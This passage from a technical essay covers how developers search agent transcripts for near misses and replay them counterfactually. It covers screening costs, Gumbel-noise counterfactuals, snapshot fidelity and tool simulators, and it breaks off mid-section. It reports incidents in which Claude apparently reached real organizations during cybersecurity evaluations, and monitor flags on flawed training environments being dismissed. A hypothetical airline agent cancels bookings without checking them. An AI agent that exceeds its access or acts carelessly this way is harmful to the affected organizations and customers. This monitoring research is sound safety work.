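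*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first, narrower attempt, Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Staff began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. To save time, the company had relied on what it calls an agentic search, which missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so the review did not include them. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

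Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The initial scan made the review affordable. Sharma and colleagues spent about 1.9 cents per transcript to check short customer-service conversations. At that price, checking all 481 million transcripts would cost about $9.1 million, compared with about $175,000 for the 9.2 million selected by the scan. Transcripts of long runs would cost more to check.

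It also raised the share of relevant transcripts, though they remained extremely rare. The four incidents took place in seven runs, about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched and 1 in 1.3 million of those Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had about 920 false alarms to read alongside the seven real cases.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of recall. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, assuming each was equally hard to find. A scan for web addresses suits only this kind of incident. For the airline, a better initial scan would look for cancellations with no earlier lookup.

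### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. If reading each flag takes $5 of staff time, reading all 10,890 flags from the single screen in the table costs about $54,000, or $60 for each near miss found. That is cheap if it leads the airline to fix a fault like the skipped lookup in the earlier example, which cost $30,000 a year. But the airline needs to find that fault only once, so the next 899 reports of it add very little.

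Too many false alarms also make reviewers careless. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue if a tool reports minor style lapses alongside serious breaches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related case involving training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

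How much a miss matters depends on how often the same conduct recurs. If ten transcripts contain the same skipped lookup and a screen has a 30 percent chance of catching each, the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, again assuming independent misses. Mohammadi's judge failed on the same invented promises almost every time. More transcripts would hardly help with a fault like that, but a different kind of check might.

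A rare and severe fault may appear in only one transcript. If the search misses it, the developer may not learn of the danger until it causes harm, and an organization that an agent has already broken into may never find out. It makes sense to accept many more false alarms to catch such faults. For common faults that do little harm, a developer can set a stricter threshold and replay only the flagged actions where the harm would be worst, or the steps that a predictor ranks as most likely to have decided the outcome.

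## What a replay can and cannot tell about one run

Suppose a screen has flagged the airline agent's unchecked cancellation, and the airline is considering adding a reminder to the agent's instructions to look up every booking before cancelling it. Engineers replay the original conversation 1,000 times with nothing changed, and the agent cancels without a lookup in 800 of the replays. In another 1,000 replays with the reminder added, it does so in 400. (These figures are invented, and the calculations below ignore sampling error.) The airline now knows how often the agent tends to skip the lookup with and without the reminder, but not whether the reminder would have prevented the original cancellation.

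### Three questions about one cancellation

| Question | Name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the agent cancel unchecked if it faced the same situation again? | Resampling | 80% |
| How often would it do so with the reminder in place? | Intervention | 40% |
| How likely is it that the agent would still have cancelled unchecked in this very run, had the reminder been there? | Counterfactual | Between 25% and 50% |

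People often confuse these questions. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that research on language models uses causal terms loosely, and they return to a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest level is association, which covers patterns in data nobody has interfered with, such as a missing lookup in a stored transcript. The next is intervention, where someone changes a condition and watches what happens in new runs. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a run that is already over if a condition had been different.

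Resampling is a kind of intervention. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls it the null intervention because it redraws the agent's decision and changes nothing else. Shah's software can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the conversation or swap the model. In each case the agent then continues with fresh random choices, so the result is a range of outcomes over new runs and doesn't establish what would have happened in the original run.

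The counterfactual can have a different answer because the old run is evidence. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for routine scans. A court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. If she died immediately after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, and the scans would have been less likely to help than if she had died two years later. An average over all patients leaves out this evidence. In the agent's case, the old run is evidence about its random draw. The agent cancelled, so the draw was one that leads to cancelling. Some of those draws might have led to cancelling even with the reminder.

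### Pearl's three steps

To make use of that evidence, Pearl represents a system as a structural causal model, in which every variable is a fixed function of its causes and some random noise. For the agent's decision,

A = f(x, U),

where A is the action, x is everything the agent has in front of it, and U is the noise. Once x and U are set, only one action is possible. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps:

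1. Infer the noise. Work out which values of U fit what actually happened (Pearl calls this abduction).
2. Change the condition, by replacing x with the edited version x′.
3. Predict. Calculate f(x′, U), using the values of U from the first step.

An ordinary replay with the reminder added leaves out the first step and draws new noise. It is a good way to estimate the effect of an intervention, but its result describes a different run. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls simulations that claim to be counterfactual without properly estimating the hidden factors "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

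### Replaying a language model's random choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token t a probability p(t), and a piece of software called the sampler picks one at random. There are several ways to write a sampler. One of them, the Gumbel-max method, draws a separate noise value for each token,

g(t) = −log(−log u), with u a random number between 0 and 1,

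and picks the token with the largest value of

log p(t) + g(t).

This method picks each token t with exactly the probability p(t), so you can't tell from the text that the sampler works this way. All the randomness is in the noise values g(t), which a replay can reuse. If the edited prompt changes the probabilities to p′(t), the replay picks the token with the largest log p′(t) + g(t), with the original g(t).

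Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this use of the method for decisions about medical treatment. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on the records, but hid the patients' glucose levels from it. Standard evaluations rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic, but they were still useful for choosing which records to read. They identified the 10 percent of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Examining one of these patients' records showed the new policy stopping treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

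Two groups brought the idea to language models in 2024. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can reproduce the noise later. Ravfogel and colleagues work with text whose noise nobody saved. They know only that the observed token had the highest total, so they draw a random value for that total, draw a lower total for every other token, and subtract log p(t) from each to get noise that fits the text. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so repeating the draw gives a probability for each counterfactual, whereas saved noise gives a single answer.

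Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in each of many answers from two small models and let the models rewrite the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when the models reused the old noise than when they used fresh noise. Even so, a trivial edit can have large effects. In one story, a Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and loses everything. When the researchers renamed her Maeve and kept the noise, the story opened the same way but ended with her lost love returning.

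The method stores noise by position in the text. If the edited run has one extra token near the start, every later token gets the noise that its neighbour had in the original run, and the two runs no longer have much useful in common. This is a serious weakness for agents, which may write hundreds of tokens before they call a tool.

### Deriving the three answers

To keep the sums short, treat the agent's decision as a single choice between cancelling and looking up the booking.

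A fresh run with the reminder cancels 40 percent of the time, whatever the agent did in the original run, because it draws new noise.

The Gumbel calculation uses one noise value for cancelling, g(c), and one for looking up, g(l). Without the reminder, the agent cancels if log 0.8 + g(c) is larger than log 0.2 + g(l), which is the same as

g(l) − g(c) < log(0.8/0.2) = log 4.

With the reminder, it cancels if

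g(l) − g(c) < log(0.4/0.6) = log(2/3).

Any noise that meets the second condition also meets the first, because 2/3 is less than 4. So the agent cancels in both cases exactly when it would cancel with the reminder, which has a probability of 0.4. We know it did cancel, which had a probability of 0.8, so we divide and get 0.4/0.8 = 50 percent.

Without the assumption about Gumbel noise, the two rates still give a range for the counterfactual. The probability b that the noise makes the agent cancel both with and without the reminder is at most 0.4, because the agent cancels only 40 percent of the time with the reminder. It is also at least 0.2. The agent looks up the booking in only 20 percent of the unchanged runs, so at most 0.2 of the 0.4 can come from noise that originally led to a lookup, and at least 0.2 must come from noise that originally led to a cancellation. Dividing both bounds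 by 0.8 again puts the counterfactual between 25 and 50 percent.

Every value in that range is possible. Suppose the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1, and without the reminder the agent cancels when u is below 0.8. The table shows three ways the agent might behave with the reminder.

| With the reminder, the agent cancels when | Cancels both with and without it (b) | Would still have cancelled in this run |
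|---|---|---|
| u is below 0.4 | 0.40 | 50% |
| a separate random number is below 0.4 | 0.32 | 40% |
| u is above 0.6 | 0.20 | 25% |

All three agents cancel 80 percent of the time without the reminder and 40 percent with it. More replays would not distinguish them, because each replay shows what the agent does with the reminder or without it, never both for the same noise. Replays can establish the two rates and the range they imply, but not where the true value lies in that range, so statisticians call the value "not identifiable".

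The range is narrow when the agent's behaviour is predictable. If the agent had cancelled in all 1,000 unchanged replays, we would learn nothing about its noise from the original run, and the counterfactual would be 40 percent, the same as the intervention. If it never cancelled with the reminder, the counterfactual would be zero. It therefore makes sense to resample first, to find out whether the distinction matters.

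### Is 50 percent the right answer?

The Gumbel method put the example at the very top of the range. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, show that with two options it always makes the two runs agree as often as they possibly can. With more options it may not. If p and q are the probabilities before and after the edit, the chance that both runs pick option i is

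1 / (1 + Σ max(p(j)/p(i), q(j)/q(i))),

where the sum runs over the other options j. Suppose that without the reminder the agent cancels 80 percent of the time and otherwise asks the customer a question, while with it the agent cancels 40 percent of the time and otherwise looks up the booking. The chance of cancelling in both is then 1/(1 + 0.25 + 1.5) = 0.364, and the counterfactual falls from 50 to 45 percent, although neither cancellation rate has changed. For a real agent that reasons at length before it acts, the answer could be anywhere between 25 and 50 percent.

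The main argument for the method is that it satisfies a condition Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an edit can change the observed outcome to an alternative only if it makes the alternative more likely relative to the observed outcome. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If an edit raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the model should still choose A. In the airline example, stability means that the reminder never causes an unchecked cancellation in a run that would otherwise have had a lookup. That rules out the bottom row of the table, where the reminder causes one in every such run, and fixes the answer at 50 percent. The assumption seems reasonable for a reminder to look up bookings, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could test it.

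With more than two outcomes, the case for stability is weaker. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 20, 30 and 50 percent to 20, 20 and 60 percent. Stability allows that a patient who had the "better" outcome without the treatment would have had the "bad" outcome with it, even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Haugh and Singal also show that other mechanisms besides Gumbel-max satisfy stability, so someone who accepts stability still has no particular reason to accept the number that Gumbel-max produces.

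In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) instead calculate the whole range and plan for the worst case in it. For recorded paths through several simulated tasks, including paths that narrowly avoided disaster, they looked for a better course of action. On the near-disaster path in a grid-navigation task where moves were very unpredictable, the plan based on the Gumbel model scored −598 in its worst case, while the plan based on the range scored 14. In the other tasks, the worst scores on such paths were equal or much closer. Trusting a single model is most dangerous where chance plays a large part, which is also where people are most likely to ask what would have happened.

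A developer that runs its own model can avoid the problem in one sense. If its sampler uses Gumbel noise and the developer has saved that noise, a replay will show what the software would have produced under the edited prompt. But a second developer could run the same model with a different sampler and get a different answer, even though the two agents behave identically in every test. It would be odd to blame one agent's design more than the other's on that basis. Ravfogel and colleagues say that their choice of Gumbel noise rests largely on precedent in research on human decision-making.

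### Agents that act on their surroundings

An agent's run also depends on chance events outside the model, such as network traffic or a customer's mood. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extends the method to cover these events. In its main test, an operator asks an agent to configure a mobile network. The agent sets up a base station, receives measurements of speed and delay, and writes a report. The operator then wants to know what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

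The system records the agent's own noise but has to infer the noise in the network. The researchers trained a neural network on a simulator to estimate which hidden conditions were likely, given the agent's action and the resulting measurements. They then replayed the agent's decision with the edited request and the agent's recorded noise, ran the simulator under the estimated conditions, and had the agent write a new report.

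*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* compares its counterfactual method with two simpler ones that start afresh with the edited request, one on the real network and one on the simulator. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which method's report was closest to the true counterfactual. It chose the counterfactual method in 92 cases, the fresh run on the real network in 8, and the fresh run on the simulator in none. The average error in predicted network speed was 0.15 for the counterfactual method, compared with 0.28 and 0.33 for the other two. So an imperfect simulator with roughly the right conditions gave better predictions than the real network with the wrong ones. The paper also covers drone navigation.

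The researchers can attach a guarantee to the result, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The system produces several candidate reports, each with a new estimate of the hidden conditions. It keeps those that score well and differ enough from the ones it already has, and stops when the best is good enough. The researchers tune the thresholds for these decisions on 150 cases where they know the true counterfactual. If R is the share of cases in which no report in the set is acceptable, the guarantee is

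P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the tuning has at least a 95 percent chance of producing thresholds that fail in at most 10 percent of cases. In the tests, the actual failure rate stayed close to the chosen limit.

This improves on a single unqualified answer, but it doesn't remove the identifiability problem. The guarantee holds on average over cases similar to those used for tuning, so it can't certify the answer for one particular run. It also requires cases with a known true counterfactual. The researchers had these only because their "real" network was an emulator, which they could run again with the same random seed. An airline can't rerun a past day with the same customers. *Look Back* (2026) instead trains a model to convert the recorded outcome directly into the outcome of a different action under the same noise. The model can learn this from pairs of outcomes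 that share their noise, but those pairs are also easiest to get from a simulator.

### What a search for near misses needs to know

A search for near misses usually needs the answer to the intervention question. The airline wants to know how much harm the agent is likely to do and whether a change would reduce it, and the agent will run with new noise when it serves future customers. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) argues that decisions never require counterfactuals. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it, but doesn't need to know what would have happened if the past had gone differently.

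The unidentifiable part cancels out in an average over all runs. Out of 1,000 requests like this one, the airline's agent cancels 800 without looking up the booking when it has no reminder, and 400 when it has one. The reminder might prevent 400 of the original unchecked cancellations and cause no new ones, or prevent 600 and cause 200. Either way, there are 400 fewer. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, counterfactuals averaged over all recorded runs give the same result as the intervention. The average must include the runs where the agent did look up the booking. If an analyst uses only the 800 flagged runs, the number the reminder would have prevented is again a range, from 400 to 600.

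Reusing noise can still save money when engineers measure the reminder's effect by comparing pairs of runs, one with the reminder and one without. With separate noise, the variance of the difference within a pair is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40. With shared Gumbel noise, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the same precision takes 40 percent fewer pairs. Lorberbom and colleagues recommend choosing the noise mechanism for this purpose, but don't claim that it is the true one. Shah leaves shared noise for later work because it is hard to keep two runs matched once their texts diverge.

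Engineers who share noise between runs should compare averages rather than count wins. With separate noise, the run with the reminder does better than its partner in 48 percent of pairs and worse in 8 percent. With shared noise, the figures are 40 percent and zero. The difference is 40 points in both cases, but the win rate depends on whether the runs share noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that the choice between shared and separate noise can change the ranking when people compare more than two models in pairs, however many samples they collect.

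The airline can work out for certain, without a replay, what would have happened in the original near miss if the customer had booked last week and sent the same message. The agent never looked at the booking date, so everything it saw before the cancellation would have been the same. With the same input and the same noise, it would have made the same choice, whatever kind of sampler it uses, and the airline would have paid an improper refund. The same reasoning applies to any fact that could not have reached the agent before it acted. Fresh replays with the old date would produce the improper refund only 80 percent of the time, because in the rest the agent would happen to look up the booking. The airline should use that rate to predict future losses from such customers, but this run was a near miss because the same run with an older booking would certainly have ended in an improper refund.

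### Responsibility for a single event

The counterfactual matters when someone has to answer for a single event. Suppose an agent cancels a corporate booking without checking first, and the airline loses $50,000. The contractor that set up the agent had agreed to include the reminder but left it out. The airline demands compensation, and the contractor replies that the agent might have cancelled the booking even with the reminder.

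Both sides are now arguing about what *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the harm would not have happened without its alleged cause. Here it is one minus the counterfactual probability, or between 50 and 75 percent. Courts often ask whether causation is more probable than not, and many have accepted it if the alleged cause more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, since a doubled risk guarantees a probability of at least 50 percent and the true figure may be higher. Leaving out the reminder exactly doubled the risk, from 40 to 80 percent, so the airline just misses the requirement that the risk more than double, although the probability that the reminder would have saved its money could be as high as 75 percent.

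Dawid and Musio describe a case of this kind, in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer because they believed its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that the drug could cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. The court found that they had not established the second point for the first two women whose cases it examined. Better data might not have settled this. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best possible data on a drug's effects can leave a range for the probability that the drug caused the harm in an individual case.

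More detail about the case can narrow the range, and an airline can get this detail more easily than a court can for a patient. Suppose that 80 and 40 percent were averages over all its customers' conversations, and that replays of the disputed conversation alone gave 95 percent without the reminder and 10 percent with it. By the same calculation as before, the probability that the reminder would have prevented the loss is between 89 and 95 percent. The contractor would have little left to dispute, provided the replays accurately reproduced the original situation.

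## Restoring the recorded situation before changing it

To replay the airline agent's cancellation, engineers first have to put the agent back in the situation it faced just before it cancelled. If they restore that situation incorrectly, they can't tell whether a different result comes from the error or from the condition they changed. They therefore need to know the replay fidelity, which is how closely an unchanged replay reproduces the original system's behaviour.

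### What has to be restored

The text the agent saw is the easiest part to restore, because a good transcript already contains it. The files and databases are harder. The restored data must include the booking record that the agent never opened, because the agent may open it in the replay.

Running programs also hold data in memory, which has to match the files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that if engineers restore only the files, a running program may still hold data that no longer exists on disk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into this problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They copied old database files back into place, but the program kept using the version in its memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the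 original.

A replay also needs the original time. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes agents that rely on the "current timestamp" without recording its value, so a restored agent reads a new time. If engineers replay the airline run two days later without resetting the clock, the booking falls outside the 24-hour limit and the refund, which was correct in the original run, looks improper.

Finally, many programs use random numbers. The seed determines the whole sequence of numbers, and a program's position in that sequence is part of its state. For instance, a simulated environment may use the next number to decide whether a tool call fails.

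### Re-execution, snapshots and cached results

One way to restore all this is to rerun the recorded actions from the beginning up to the point of interest. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before they change anything, their software checks that every tool result matches the recorded one byte for byte. This works because the simulation always responds to the same actions in the same way. A live reservation system does not, so it would soon fail the check. Rerunning actions can also repeat real effects, such as paying a refund a second time.

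A much faster way is to save a snapshot of the files and memory during the original run and load it later. Dong and colleagues found that restoring a coding agent by re-execution took an average of 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions. Their system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. It takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a snapshot and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. For a thousand replays, restoring would take about two seconds instead of four hours, not counting the agent's own running time.

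However, a snapshot has to be taken before anyone knows whether the run will be interesting, and it covers only the sandbox, the agent's isolated environment. Restoring it doesn't undo a sent email or a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a restored agent that retries a bank transfer under a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a second transfer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the results of irreversible actions and returning those results during a replay instead of repeating the actions. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll an agent back.

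Engineers can extend this idea to every tool and return only stored (cached) results, so that the replay touches no real system. This works as long as the agent repeats its recorded calls. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) returns an error for any call with no recorded counterpart. The airline's transcript contains no lookup, so an agent that behaved better in the replay by looking up the booking would get an error instead of a date. Even a small difference in how the agent words a request can prevent it from matching a recorded call. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) fills such gaps with a tool simulator, a model that supplies a plausible result.

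A cache can also return the wrong result without an error. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. A cache that matches only the command returns the old contents on the second read. The paper's system reuses a result only if the agent's whole sequence of tool calls matches a recorded one. Otherwise it runs the new calls in a copy of the sandbox.

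Sending the new calls to the live service is not a safe substitute for restoring the recorded situation. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on live services, only 33 percent of the recorded results came back identical. Almost all the other completed calls returned a different result without an error, so an engineer watching for errors would have missed the change.

Re-execution and snapshots handle new behaviour better, because the restored environment can respond to calls that the original agent never made. But they also fail when the agent needs something outside the copy. For example, an agent that decides to check the customer's card can't do so if the sandbox has no copy of the payment service.

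Many old transcripts have no saved snapshot or copy of the starting files. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tried to rebuild the starting point of real coding sessions from the transcripts alone. AI agents restored the files that appeared in each transcript, inferred missing contents and installed the software the session needed. They then repeated the recorded tool calls, and a model scored each result from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the original. The average score was 0.9175, and human reviewers accepted 82.6 percent of the rebuilt workspaces. The researchers left out tasks that depended on remote systems or logins they could not reproduce.

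That score is impressive, but it covers only the part of the world that the original agent touched. A near miss usually depends on something the agent did not read. Shi and colleagues allow files that seem irrelevant to remain as empty placeholders, and the airline's booking record might well seem irrelevant if the transcript never mentions its contents. A rebuilt database could match every recorded tool result and still have no booking date, or an invented one. The airline would have to take the date from its own records.

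### Identical snapshots, different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that looks perfect leads to the same run. They chose 24 intermediate states across six task domains in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for testing agents. A script that knew the correct answers continued each task in place of a language model, which removed the model as a source of variation.

The environment made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5 or 20 percent, and the script retried failed calls. The researchers compared snapshots by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data, and every restored copy's hash matched the original's. They then compared the pattern of successful and failed calls, and the final state, with those of the live run. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the runs differed.

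| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and re-executed prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored snapshot, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored snapshot, with its position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The snapshot didn't record the position in the random sequence. If the live run had used 12 random numbers when the researchers saved the snapshot, its next tool call used the thirteenth, but a restored copy with the same seed started again at the first. All five copies restarted at the same point, so they matched one another exactly but still differed from the live run. Two unrelated sequences of failures would have produced different runs in about 45 and 84 percent of states. The restored copies differed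 from the live run in 38 and 83 percent, so using the same seed had barely helped.

Re-execution avoided the fault because it drew the same random numbers on the way to the chosen state. Saving the random number generator's position with the snapshot also removed every difference.

The script kept retrying until it succeeded, so an engineer who checked only the final grade would have concluded that the replays were perfect. This matters for near misses because harm may depend on a failed lookup. When a lookup fails, one agent might try again, while another might give up and cancel the booking anyway.

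The experiment proves that matching hashes are not enough, but it does not measure how much this harms replays of real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that nobody has measured whether such differences change a language model's behaviour. The zeros are also limited evidence, because the 24 states were not a random sample. Even if they had been, finding no differences would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent.

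### A standard for replay fidelity

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should first report a measured agreement rate, which they call a replay certificate. For the airline, the procedure would be:

1. Decide whether the question requires an exact match or only similar rates of behaviour, and set the required agreement in advance.
2. Restore the situation and let the run continue with nothing edited.
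3. Compare it with the live run, or with a separate run rebuilt by re-execution. Comparing restored copies only with one another is not enough.
4. Report the rate of agreement, and count the attempts at restoration that failed.
5. Test whether the comparison can detect faults planted on purpose.

The researchers changed a single field in a snapshot 45 times, and the hash detected every change. But a hash can't detect a fault in something the snapshot leaves out, so the comparison with a live run is necessary.

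Several methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure already replay runs from an intermediate point, but none of those that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reported such a rate. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a close precedent, studied what happens when software replaces part of an agent's history with a summary. At 590 points where this happened in AppWorld, the researchers re-executed the recorded code and let the agent continue with either the fuller history or the new summary. At the first step, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 runs than the fuller history.

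Min and colleagues checked that both versions started from the same place by hashing the task and the recorded code, but they did not hash the state the code produced. The same code can produce different states if chance or an outside change affects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such variation in small tests of AppWorld, so the comparison is probably sound, but nobody has checked the 590 states.

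An unedited control also shows how stable the original result was. Canale and Soulis replayed 65 recorded successes five times each, starting with the agent's own action. For 24 of those successes, the agent failed in at least two of the five replays. Without a control, they could easily have blamed a change to those runs for failures that would have happened anyway.

### When a replay has to be exact

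A counterfactual about one particular run requires an exact replay, including the random choices. Estimating the probability of harm only requires the restored agent to skip the lookup as often as the original would have, even if it words its messages differently each time.

Exact replay is often impossible when another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same requests with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. All 34 responses matched on a system they controlled. Four is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

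A model can give different responses to the same request even at temperature zero, where it always picks its most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed fixes only the random choices. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different responses.

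*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the other requests in the batch. Under ordinary batching, the model produced the same text in 53 percent of comparisons. But the tool call changed in two of a separate set of 188 requests that called for a tool. An agent's wording may therefore vary much more than its actions, although even that rate of change could add up over a run with many calls.

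Developers who run their own models can remove this variation, but customers of a hosted model can't. Qi and colleagues keep the layout of the batch fixed for the request they want to reproduce. In their tests, this made responses less than 1 percent slower than ordinary batching.

*LLM-42* (2026) lists safety audits among the tasks that require results identical to the last bit. That is too strict for an audit that estimates a rate. If the airline's agent skips the lookup in 80 percent of runs because of its ordinary random choices, tiny rounding differences add little variation, provided they don't consistently make skipping more or less likely.

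The airline still has to check that the rates match, and it has only one original run of each conversation. It could replay 200 past conversations once each, with nothing changed, and compare how often the agent skipped the lookup in the originals and in the replays. If the rate is about 80 percent, chance could produce a gap of up to 8 points, so the check might miss a restoration fault that shifts the rate by less than that. The airline should choose the conversations at random. If it used only runs flagged for a skipped lookup, the original rate would be 100 percent, and even perfect replays would show a lower one.

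Two versions that start from the same restored copy can give a fair comparison even if the copy is slightly wrong. If the agent skips fewer lookups with a reminder than without one, the reminder caused the difference in that copy. Showing that the result also applies to the original situation requires the check against the live run.

### Changing the agent's memory but not the world

Once the restoration is good enough, engineers can change a condition in the world, such as the booking date, or edit the history that the agent sees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of history edit, shown here with airline examples.

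| Edit | What changes | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | An earlier error is corrected | The agent misquoted the refund policy, and engineers correct the quotation |
| Provenance swap | The same words come from a different source | The booking date appears as a tool result instead of the customer's claim |
| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the original | Small talk replaces a long dispute about baggage |
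| Counterfactual injection | An error, outdated value or summary is added | An old note gives the wrong booking date |

A placebo history helps separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its length. The source of a statement can also matter a great deal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims and changed only whether they appeared as the model's own reasoning or came from elsewhere. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the error by 23 to 93 percentage points.

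An edited history may no longer match the state of the environment. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong booking early in a run, and engineers later delete the mistake from its history but leave the database unchanged. When the agent looks up the booking, it finds a cancellation it has no record of making. It might apologise, investigate or try to restore the booking. The engineers can't learn from this what the agent would have done without the mistake, because the booking would then still exist.

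To answer that question, they can restart before the mistake, or correct both the history and the database. Editing only the history shows only how the text affects the agent once the damage is done. The damage itself can have a large effect. In the ChainSWE benchmark, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started each one from a correctly repaired copy of the code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on the code left by earlier fixes. Correcting the agent's memory of those fixes would not have repaired the code.

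Some mismatches between the agent's memory and the world are realistic. If a colleague changes a booking after the agent has read it, the agent's information is outdated, and a replay can fairly test whether the agent checks again before acting. The engineers then have to include the colleague's change in the scenario, with the time and a record of who made it.

Changing the booking date in the original near miss is safer, because the agent had not read that date. But other records, such as the payment and the confirmation email, depend on it. If engineers change only the booking, a careful agent may find a week-old booking with a payment from this morning and reasonably conclude that the database is wrong. Engineers have to change all the records that a real week-old booking would have created.

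## Simulating the parts of the world that cannot be restored

The airline can restore a copy of its database, but it has no copy of the bank that pays the refund or the customer in the chat. If the agent needs a response from either during a replay, engineers have to contact the real bank or customer, or supply a substitute.

### Why live systems are off limits

A replay for near misses deliberately steers the agent towards harm. If engineers replayed the cancellation with an old booking on live systems, every improper refund would pay out real money. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the harms a test is meant to forecast, such as a leak of sensitive information, could happen during the test. Read-only access avoids most of the danger, but the agent then can't cancel anything, so engineers can't see what would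 follow from a cancellation.

Engineers usually use a language model as a tool simulator instead. Given a description d of the environment, the history h of earlier calls and results, and the agent's new call a, it draws a result o from

p(o | d, h, a).

A world model is any model that predicts how an environment responds to actions, so a tool simulator is one kind of world model.

The simulator has to keep track of changes even when they produce no output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes report.txt and the computer prints nothing. If the agent tries to open the file many steps later, it should get an error. Likewise, after the airline's agent cancels a booking, a second lookup should show it as cancelled.

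ToolEmu, an early simulator from 2024, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu cut testing time from about 8 hours in a real sandbox to about 15 minutes. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures it found were real risks.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, using replays of conversations with an older one. It has five steps:

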